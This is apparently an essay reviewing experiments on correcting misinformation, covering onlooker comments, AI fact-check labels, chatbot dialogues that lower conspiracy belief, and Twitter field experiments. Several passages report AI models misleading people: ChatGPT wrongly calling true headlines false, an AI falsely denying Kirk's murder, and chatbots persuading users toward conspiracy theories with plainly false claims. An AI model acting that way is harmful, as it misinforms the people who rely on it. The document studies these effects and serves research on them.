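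A comment with 150 likes didn't consistently move onlookers more than a comment with ten, as it should have if they were going along with the crowd. Most of the effect on onlookers therefore probably comes from learning that someone disputes the claim. Onlookers have much less reason than Dana to worry about what the rest of the thread thinks.

### How large the effect on onlookers is

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the most recent multi-country test, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In March 2021, they surveyed 1,000 people in each of three countries: Brazil, India and the UK. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts without comments. Another saw a short user comment debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the comment together with a preview of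 a fact-check from a news organization.

The only significant effect on belief was in India, with the link. Willingness to share false posts followed much the same pattern. Correcting some posts didn't make people more or less suspicious of the others.

The estimates are fairly similar to those from the European experiments, though the findings seem contradictory at first. The table shows how much corrections lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts. Both teams used four-point scales. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

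| Country and year | Comment alone | Comment with fact-check link |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2022 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Italy, 2022 | not significant | 0.12* |
| Germany, 2023 | 0.10* | 0.16* |
| UK, 2021 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Brazil, 2021 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| India, 2021 | 0.08 | 0.16* |

Stöckel and colleagues had more participants and showed each of them some posts with corrections and some without, which made their estimates more precise. Altay and colleagues assigned each person to one group, with about 330 people per group in each country. An effect of 0.10 can be statistically significant in the larger experiment and not in the smaller one, even if their results are consistent.

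The UK results look different, plausibly because British participants hardly believed the COVID-19 claims to begin with. The published percentages imply that without a correction they rated the false claims at roughly 0.85 out of 3, compared with about 1.5 in India, so there was less belief to remove. However, the differences between countries were not statistically significant, and each country had its own set of posts.

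A short comment from a stranger probably lowers an onlooker's belief by around a tenth of a point on a scale that spans three points. This is a small change for one reader, although a popular thread can have many readers. The comments were much shorter than a typical fact-check, and participants couldn't click the links. Altay and colleagues accept that longer corrections might have worked better, and an AI can write longer ones with no extra effort.

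### AI and human correctors in the same feed

An AI might persuade onlookers better than a stranger does because people expect software to be impartial, or less well because they don't trust it. Earlier comparisons found no difference between automated and human corrections. One compared corrections from other users with "related stories" chosen by an algorithm, and another compared replies from a bot and from a person to COVID-19 misinformation on Facebook.

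Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, tested the question with 1,576 American parents whose children had not been fully vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Most parents saw a Reddit-style discussion thread in which someone claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. In some threads an account called "AI_checker" corrected the claim, and in others a human user posted the same correction word for word.

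In some threads, another user then replied that even if the vaccine didn't cause multiple sclerosis, their children weren't having sex and so didn't need it. Either no one answered this second claim, the bot repeated its original correction, or the bot or a user addressed the new claim. The table shows the accuracy of parents' beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most accurate.

| What parents saw | Autoimmune claim | "No need" claim |
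|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the vaccine | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| Autoimmune claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | not reported |
| Autoimmune claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | not reported |
| Second claim added, unanswered | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Second claim added, bot repeats itself | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Second claim added, bot answers it | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Second claim added, user answers it | 3.50 | 3.61 |

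After a single claim, parents who saw the bot's correction had significantly more accurate beliefs than parents who saw nothing (*p* = .04), while parents who saw the user's correction did not. The difference between the bot and the user was not significant either, so these results don't show that the bot was the better corrector. The test was also demanding because the comparison group never saw the false claim. To produce more accurate beliefs than that group's, a correction had to undo any damage from the claim and then leave parents better informed than before.

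Once the second claim appeared, none of the differences were significant. Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change when the argument went on, but the averages suggest a less dramatic reading. Beliefs about the autoimmune claim stayed 0.16 to 0.24 points above those of parents who saw nothing, not far below the bot's original gain of 0.27. Parents who saw the second claim go unanswered were about as accurate as parents who never saw it, so a correction had little damage to repair. The second claim is also closer to an argument than to a plain factual error, which may make it harder to refute.

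None of the corrections changed parents' general attitude to the vaccine. Even after the bot's successful correction, it was 7.59 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.56 for parents who saw nothing. People can evidently drop a false belief about a vaccine without viewing the vaccine more favorably.

The experiment probably understates how much a source cue could matter, because many parents didn't notice who was speaking. Depending on the group, 46% to 60% correctly remembered whether a bot or a user had made the first correction, and 37% to 49% did for the second. Missing the source may be realistic for someone scrolling through a feed, but it makes the experiment a weak test of how people respond when they know an AI is correcting somebody.

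#### Labels on posts by fellow Republicans

Hegemann studied behaviour in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. In September 2025 she recruited 1,450 US Republicans and gave them a Facebook-like feed where they could react to, share or comment on posts. In the posts, fictional Republican users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Each misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or a label from independent fact-checkers, other users (like a Community Note) or an AI.

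In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), participants engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. AI labels reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, other users' labels by 2.1 and fact-checkers' labels by 1.0, which was not significant. AI labels did significantly better than fact-checkers' labels and about as well as other users'. Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would do worst, partly because a 2020 study had found that they made Republicans more willing to share false posts. He suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased.

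These results come from the 1,209 participants who engaged with at least one post. When Hegemann also included the other participants, the AI labels still worked better than the fact-checkers' labels, but the fact-checkers' labels now had a significant effect of 1.5 points. So fact-checkers probably do have some influence on Republicans. The labels also made participants engage relatively more with true posts than with false ones, rather than simply discouraging engagement.

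All of these effects are small, and they are effects on engagement rather than belief. A participant might doubt a post but share it because it supports their side, or comment on it to disagree. Nobody asked participants in the main analysis whether they thought Trump's statements were true.

Other evidence also suggests that an AI label makes little difference to what readers believe. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, some of whom read fact-checks described as AI-assisted. These fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones, including people who had no positive view of AI beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI made Republicans see less political bias, which fits Hegemann's suggestion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages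 doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result for messages about public policy, which shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. However, these experiments used generic labels, and readers may have political associations with a named AI that has a well-known owner, such as Grok.

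### When an AI is wrong or unsure

Whether a correction is right may matter more than who makes it. The best-known evidence of harm is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues with 2,159 Americans. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true, and showed its answers to participants. The model was good at identifying false headlines but poor at identifying true ones. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

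Compared with people who saw no fact-check, participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks were 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that it called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe false headlines about which it was unsure. The second result is more surprising, because admitting uncertainty seems responsible. Perhaps people expected a false claim to get a clear denial and took the lack of one as mild support. But ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the result might have more to do with those two headlines than with hedging in general.

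DeVerna and colleagues found that human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's answers had no significant effect. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Most of the gain came from people believing more true headlines, where ChatGPT's answers were least useful. The human fact-checks also opened with a plain verdict, and the researchers collected the data for them in 2024, a year after the rest. The gap therefore reflects how accurate and clear the fact-checks were, and possibly when people read them, as well as who wrote them.

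Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, much as Marcus chooses to tag Grok. Those who looked were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false. The answers didn't necessarily mislead them, because people may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the verdict. If requesters on X do the same, some of them are looking for support for what they already believe rather than information.

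An AI that wrongly rejects true claims does more harm on an ordinary feed than in an experiment, because most news that people share is true. Suppose that 5% of posts are false, and an AI checks all of them, with ChatGPT 3.5's record of calling 90% of false items and 20% of true items false. The share of its "false" verdicts that are correct would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.19.$$

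About four in five of its corrections would be wrong, and the European experiments suggest that onlookers would believe the wrong ones about as readily as the correct ones. If the AI wrongly rejected only 1% of true posts, 83% of its corrections would be right. Users pick out suspicious posts for Grok to check, so a higher proportion of those are presumably false, but the error rate on true posts still strongly affects whether public corrections do any good.

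ChatGPT 3.5 answered from its training data and often had no information about recent events, which DeVerna and colleagues called the "breaking news problem". They suggested giving models live search, which chatbots now commonly have, and later models have removed much of the problem. This may help explain why Renault, Mosleh and Rand got better results with newer systems. DeVerna and colleagues' finding that people follow wrong verdicts will probably hold up better than their null result, because it depends on readers rather than on the model, and Grok was still having trouble with breaking news during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

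### Participants had no face to lose

In all of the simulated feeds, someone else had written the post, so participants could decide that pasteurized milk is just as nutritious, or that a vaccine doesn't cause multiple sclerosis, without admitting a mistake to anyone. The Republicans in Hegemann's study had a little more at stake because the posts came from their own side. So did the conservatives in Nyhan and Reifler's study, who read a correction of something a Republican president had implied. Their stake was party loyalty, though, which is different from having made the false claim under their own names.

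That difference could be large, because Deutsch and Gerard's students were much less willing to abandon an answer once they had written it down. Dana is more committed than they were, since she published her claim to people she knows. The effects on onlookers may therefore overstate how much a public correction would change her mind, and they don't measure how likely she is to retract the claim.

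The surveys also gave participants little opportunity or reason for backlash. Participants mostly rated claims on a scale and couldn't argue with the corrector as they could with a chatbot. They could comment in Hegemann's feed, but the post's author was fictional and no real followers were watching, so participants had no real person to defend or impress. An experiment would be closer to Dana's situation if participants chose a post and shared it with people they know before the correction appeared.

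## Experiments with one-to-one AI conversations

In another group of experiments, an LLM corrects people's own beliefs in a private chat. The effects are much larger than in the simulated feeds, often more than ten points on a 100-point scale, while a stranger's comment in a feed moved onlookers by the equivalent of about three. None of the experiments compared a private conversation with one that other people could read, so they didn't directly test whether privacy explains the larger effects. It might, since people can change their minds in a private chat without anyone they know finding out, but the experiments give some reasons to doubt this.

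### The standard procedure

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the method in two experiments with Americans. Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The LLM GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the LLM received each participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue the participant out of the theory. Each conversation had three rounds of messages and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group chatted with the same LLM about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the original statement again.

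The analysis included only people who had started at 50 or above. Such a group will usually drift down a little when asked twice, because some of the high first ratings were flukes. The control group shows how large that drift is, and a regression takes it out:

$$\text{after}_i = a + b\,T_i + c\,\text{before}_i + e_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if person *i* discussed the conspiracy theory and 0 if they discussed something else, and $e_i$ covers everything the equation leaves out. The number of interest is *b*, the average difference in final belief between people who discussed the conspiracy theory and people with the same starting rating who discussed something else.

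The effect *b* was −16.8 points in the first experiment and −12.3 in the second. In the first, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted those participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change in belief since the end of the chat. Belief fell less among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but it still fell about 6 points more than in the control group.

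The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which are very large for a correction. This is partly because everyone began in the upper half of the scale, so the first ratings were close together (their standard deviation was about 15 points in the first experiment). The drop in points is easier to interpret.

The original dataset also had errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public data. The researchers corrected their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work with Reifler started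 the worry about backfire, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Facts, tone and length

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people in total, to find out which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs. They varied one feature at a time.

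| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
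| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

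Rapport seems to have mattered little. Without facts, the AI was about as warm as in the standard conversation but persuaded far fewer people. When instructed only to inform, it was much less warm but lowered belief just as far. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) similarly found no significant difference between arguments tailored to a person's information and those tailored to their values, among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud.

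Still, each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so a cold tone could have reduced the effect by 3 points undetected. Manner does appear to affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research which found that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information is wrong. None of these experiments tested insults, which Grok could plausibly use when it replies on X.

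The single message is the version most like a public reply. It kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. So the chance to answer back, which Dana has in a private chat and mostly lacks in a thread, may account for less of the effect than one might expect. But the single message responded to reasons that participants had just written at length. If Marcus tags Grok under Dana's post, Grok has her statistic but perhaps nothing about why she believes it.

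### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

Old, popular conspiracy theories, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, could be unusually easy to debunk because few people have much at stake in them and counterevidence has accumulated for decades. Three later experiments covered harder subjects.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with it about working from home, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 more than the statement. The statement alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the unrelated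 chat, close to what the AI achieved without facts. A Grok reply of just "false" would probably have an effect closer to that of the statement than to that of a full conversation.

The effect faded more than in the 2024 experiments. When 896 participants returned about a month later, roughly half of the immediate effect remained. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 and then risen only to 70.3. The effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime. The conversations didn't improve attitudes to Jews overall, but they raised favourability by about 7 points among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable.

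*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that began within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 believers) and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 believers). A third group read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the event. The table shows how much further belief fell after the debunking conversation than in each comparison group. All the differences are significant except the one marked with an asterisk.

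| Belief | Trump: unrelated chat | Trump: fact sheet | Kirk: unrelated chat | Kirk: fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | 7.0 | 3.2* | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| There are hidden factors | 7.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

On people's own theories, the fact sheet did barely a point better than a conversation about cats and dogs. Facts that don't address a person's particular reasons apparently do little, although the AI conversation was also interactive, unlike the sheet. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more came out. That also worked, which suggests that facts aren't the only thing that changes beliefs. The AI also made errors about breaking news, wrongly telling people in 34 of the Kirk conversations that Kirk had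 not been murdered.

The Trump experiment may also show some backlash in private. Thirty-two people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none with the fact sheet. Some may have had technical problems or got bored, but annoyed people also leave when they have no audience to perform for. As a sensible precaution, the main analysis counted them as unchanged, but this would miss anyone who left angrier and more convinced.

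### Talking to an AI or to a person

If people accept correction from a chatbot because no human will think less of them, the same conversation should be less persuasive when they believe a human is typing. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) noted that people may be reluctant to admit doubt to another person, and that talking privately to an LLM makes this less socially risky. In their experiment, 955 people had a two-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the LLM wrote in a human-like style.

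Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, but belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by only 5. Dana's crime statistic isn't a conspiracy theory, so the 5-point drop may be the better guide to how much a chatbot would change her belief.

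In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine to debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among people who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected a larger drop among those who knew it was an AI.

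This study also measured threat to face by asking, for example, whether the replies had damaged the participant's sense of self-worth. Participants who were told their partner was an AI reported slightly more threat than those who were told it was human, the reverse of the prediction. Threat to face had no detectable relationship with final belief once the analysis controlled for the other measures. The partner's perceived neutrality was a better predictor of final belief, and participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

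The advantage for humans could partly be an artefact. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group to compare with everyone who got the AI label. The LLM also rewrote its messages to sound human in both groups, which might have seemed odd coming from an AI. Even so, the two studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that these conversations work because a machine can't judge you. They are weaker evidence about Dana's colleagues, because the supposed human was a stranger participants would never meet again, and Goffman expected strangers to matter less.

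### Conversations that make people believe false claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief.

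| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was making things up. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, although about a quarter of the claims in the arguments for the theories were plainly false. For Grok 4, 82% were. Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate claims removed most of the harm, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. Some harm remained because a selection of true facts can still mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories,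 and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

After a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers had arranged for those participants to be corrected immediately, and somebody misled by a chatbot at home might never be corrected. If privacy does make people easier to persuade, it will help an AI that is wrong as much as one that is right. It also removes the onlookers who might have noticed the mistake.

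The fourth experiment came closer to testing the difference between private belief and public speech. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points with each of the two models, Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant.

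Belief had moved about as far in both directions, so it can't explain the gap. The gap was also just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved the way the AI argued. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods damages their reputation. This fits the reputation account, in which Dana might stop repeating her statistic as soon as she suspects that others could show it's wrong, whatever she privately thinks of the crime rate. But the participants only imagined publishing their posts, and the imagined readers would have seen what participants wrote after the conversation, not the AI's correction.

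### Whether it matters that nobody is watching

Tailored evidence made the difference, and privacy alone was not enough. People were also in private when they read the fact sheet, when the AI argued without facts, when they were given a statement that their belief was dangerous, and when they chatted about cats and dogs. None of these lowered belief in their own theories by more than about 4 points.

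It might still be true that people accept the evidence only because they can do so unobserved. Write $F(e,a)$ for the average fall in belief, where *e* is 1 if the AI gives tailored evidence and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* is 1 if people the participant knows can see the exchange and 0 if they can't. The experiments estimate $F(1,0) - F(0,0)$, the effect of evidence in private. The effect of the audience on the correction is

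$$[F(1,1) - F(0,1)] - [F(1,0) - F(0,0)].$$

The second bracket is about 13 points in several of these studies. If the first were also 13, an audience would make no difference. If it were 5, correcting people in public would remove more than half of the benefit, and if it were 16, an audience would increase the benefit. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities because no experiment included a condition with an audience (*a* = 1).

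One result from *Just the Facts* is slightly more relevant to public correction. Participants reported how many people close to them had agreed with their theory. For the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points for all participants. Perhaps a belief that friends share is harder to give up, even in a private conversation. But the overall trend was not statistically significant, and sharing a belief with friends is different from having them watch someone correct it.

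Several other features of these conversations could also explain why they work better than comments in a feed.

| Feature | Did the experiments vary it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored evidence | Yes | Without facts and reasoning, most of the effect disappeared |
| Length | Yes | Halving the replies made no detectable difference |
| Politeness and warmth | Partly | Less warmth made no detectable difference; insults untested |
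| Consent to take part | No | Everyone had agreed to a study |
| Payment | No | Participants came from paid survey panels |
| Privacy | No | Nobody had an audience of people they knew |

Participants in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid, whereas Dana never agreed to let Grok check her post and nobody pays her to read its answer. Ballot and colleagues paid £6 an hour and chose people who had already said they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Participants in *Just the Facts* didn't know when they signed up that the subject was conspiracy theories, but they had agreed to finish a survey, and someone who wants to be paid will sit through an argument that they'd scroll past on X. The AI's reputation could matter too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that warnings about bias made an LLM less convincing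 in conversation.

The chats weren't completely private. Researchers read the answers, and the survey platform handled them. On the consent screen for the 2024 experiments, the team told participants that it might share their answers with other researchers or put them in online repositories after removing identifying information. It did post the conversations on a website where anyone can browse them. Participants were anonymous, though, so friends who read the conversations would have no way of knowing who wrote them.

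Because researchers read the ratings, participants might report a lower number to seem reasonable, without having changed their minds. Rabb and colleagues reply that the bare statement about a dangerous conspiracy theory should have created the same pressure, yet it had much less effect. This is only partly convincing, since it is probably more awkward to hold on to a belief after a patient conversation than after a single line of text. The follow-up ratings in the 2024 experiments are better evidence of real belief change, because to fake them, participants would have had to remember two months later roughly what number they had given and still want to please the researchers.

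## Field experiments that corrected or messaged real social media users

The people who discussed their beliefs with a chatbot had signed up for a study, usually for money. In field experiments, researchers message social media users who have posted something false or abusive and record what they post afterwards. This is much closer to Dana's situation, but researchers can only guess what the users believe. One experiment found that public corrections made people's later sharing slightly worse, and another found that a private message made it slightly better. The obvious explanation is the audience, but the difference could also come from the messages, which said very different things.

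### Polite public corrections on Twitter

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied 2,000 Twitter users who had shared at least one of 11 political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false. One article claimed that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country, and another that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers excluded anyone with more than 10,000 followers and estimated, from the accounts that users followed, that about three-quarters were conservative.

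Martel and colleagues' 2025 paper analyses how users in this same experiment responded to the corrections. The 2021 paper covers what users shared next.

The corrections came from 12 automated accounts with the names and photos of white American men. The researchers first let the accounts age for about three months, bought each one 1,000 followers, and had them retweet politicians and news outlets. A typical reply, quoted in MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, began "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true" and linked to Snopes. The accounts sent 1,586 replies before Twitter's security systems stopped them, and 1,456 of the replies arrived. No LLM was involved, and users had every reason to think a person was writing to them, so the results are about correction by apparent human strangers.

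Chance decided the day on which each user's correction would go out. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. On any given day, they could compare users who had just been corrected with users whose turn hadn't come:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{q}_{\text{just corrected}} - \bar{q}_{\text{not yet corrected}}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average quality of the news sources that a group retweeted over 24 hours. A big news story affects both groups, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

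In the day after a correction, the accuracy of the sources that users retweeted fell by about 1%. The partisan lean of their political retweets rose by a little over 1%, and the toxicity of the language in their retweets rose by about 3%. The tweets that users wrote themselves did not change significantly.

These effects are small. If someone's retweeted sources had scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy, a 1% fall would lower the score to 49.5. According to 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), a set of study notes on the paper, the corrected group included 132 people who never received their correction. If those people were unaffected, the effect on everyone else was about 9% larger than the estimate, which is still small. The subheading of the MIT News story overstates the result by saying that users "post even more misinformation" after a correction. The average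 quality of their retweets fell for a day, which could happen without anyone sharing more false stories.

The researchers did not ask for consent, because people who knew about the experiment might have behaved differently. MIT's ethics board waived consent because it judged the risk minimal. The researchers also never told users about the experiment afterwards. Twitter wouldn't let them send private messages to people who didn't follow their accounts, and they decided that a public explanation would violate users' privacy by revealing to their followers that they had been in a study of false news. That worry is reasonable, although any followers who read the corrections could already see that the user had shared a false story.

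### Embarrassment as an explanation

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the corrections did harm by diverting attention. People retweet quickly and spend longer on their own tweets, so a distraction should harm retweets more. He suggested to MIT News that people corrected in public may think less about accuracy and more about social worries, such as embarrassment. The damage was slightly greater when the correcting account seemed to belong to the user's own party. Goffman's theory of face could explain this if people care more about how their own side sees them. Dislike of the other side would predict the opposite.

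The experiment can't show whether Rand is right about embarrassment, because no group received the same correction in private and nobody asked the users how they felt. The users in the comparison group hadn't yet received any correction. A direct message from a stranger saying "that article you shared is false" might have annoyed people just as much, since reactance doesn't require onlookers.

The corrections may also have had hardly any audience. 1cademy reports that they arrived about 81 days after the original tweets, and few followers would scroll back that far to find a stranger's reply. If onlookers did cause the damage, the users probably imagined most of them. The delay itself could have done some damage, because it's unsettling when a stranger digs up an old post. If Marcus had tagged Grok an hour after Dana posted, she would have had more real readers and less reason to feel that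 somebody had gone looking for her.

The experiment didn't measure belief, either. A user could have accepted that the Ukraine story was false and then retweeted something nasty out of irritation. The experiment also left out onlookers, whose beliefs tend to move slightly towards a correction. In University of Exeter's *Twitter experiment finds correcting misinformation makes problem worse*, Mosleh uses the result to caution against encouraging people to correct each other online. To justify that advice, we would need to estimate the benefit to onlookers and compare it with a 1% fall in the quality of one person's retweets. The fall may not be general. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users whose posts had received a Community Note and found no reliable improvement, but no clear overall deterioration,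 in the mix of what they posted.

### Why sharing can change without belief

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, give a good reason not to infer people's beliefs from their retweets. They showed 1,015 Americans a set of true and false headlines. Half the participants, chosen at random, judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it. When false headlines suited participants' politics, the first group rated 18.2% of them accurate, but the second group would consider sharing 37.4%. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans in the first group thought it was accurate, and 51% of those in the second would consider sharing it.

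Another of their experiments estimated why people share false headlines. Some participants had to rate the accuracy of every headline just before saying whether they would share it, and others went straight to the sharing question. Write $F_0$ for the proportion of false headlines that people would share without rating them, and $F_1$ for the proportion after rating them. The part of false sharing that comes from not thinking about accuracy is

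$$\frac{F_0 - F_1}{F_0}.$$

Inattention accounted for 51% of the sharing of false headlines. Another 33% came from people who thought about the headline and wrongly judged it accurate, and 16% from people who judged it inaccurate and would share it anyway. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, and the figures depend on the headlines they picked. Still, if inattention causes about half of false sharing, a correction that flusters someone could lower the quality of their retweets without changing their beliefs.

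### A private message asking about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues then tested whether a reminder about accuracy would improve what people shared on Twitter. They started with people who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as very untrustworthy. Twitter allowed direct messages only to an account's followers, so the researchers created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and followed people from a list of about 136,000. About 8% followed back, and 5,379 people remained after further screening.

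Each user received a private message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a single non-political headline was. The researchers didn't expect answers, and designed the message so that just reading the first line would make users think about accuracy. They again randomised the date of the message and looked at users' activity over the next 24 hours.

Before the message, the sources people shared averaged 0.34 for trustworthiness, on a scale where fact-checkers gave Breitbart 0.16 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The message raised the average by 0.007, or 2.1%. That estimate includes days when people posted nothing and so couldn't have improved. On days when they would have posted, the rise was 4.8%. The researchers reran the analysis in 192 ways and found a significant improvement in 82% of them, so the result is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of method.

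The improvement appeared in plain retweets but not in posts that people had written or commented on. Retweets were also what changed in the public correction experiment. Both results fit the idea that a message can shift attention towards or away from accuracy, and that quick decisions are the easiest to influence.

As in the other experiment, users never learned that they were in a study. Ethics boards at Yale and MIT approved the design, and the researchers kept the tweet data private because it might have revealed who the users were.

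#### Two differences at once

Mosleh contrasted the two results by saying that "direct public corrections were found to make things worse", unlike subtle reminders. But "direct" and "public" are separate differences. One message contradicted something the user had posted, and the other asked for an opinion on a headline the user had nothing to do with. These are two of four possible combinations:

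| | Only the recipient can see it | Other people can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the user's own post | Not tested | Quality of retweeted sources fell by about 1% |
| Asks about an unrelated headline | Quality of shared sources rose by 2.1% | Not tested |

If a private contradiction also lowered quality by 1%, the harm would come from being contradicted, and the audience would make no difference to corrections. If a private contradiction raised quality by 2%, the audience would account for the entire gap. The two experiments provide no evidence for favouring either possibility over the other.

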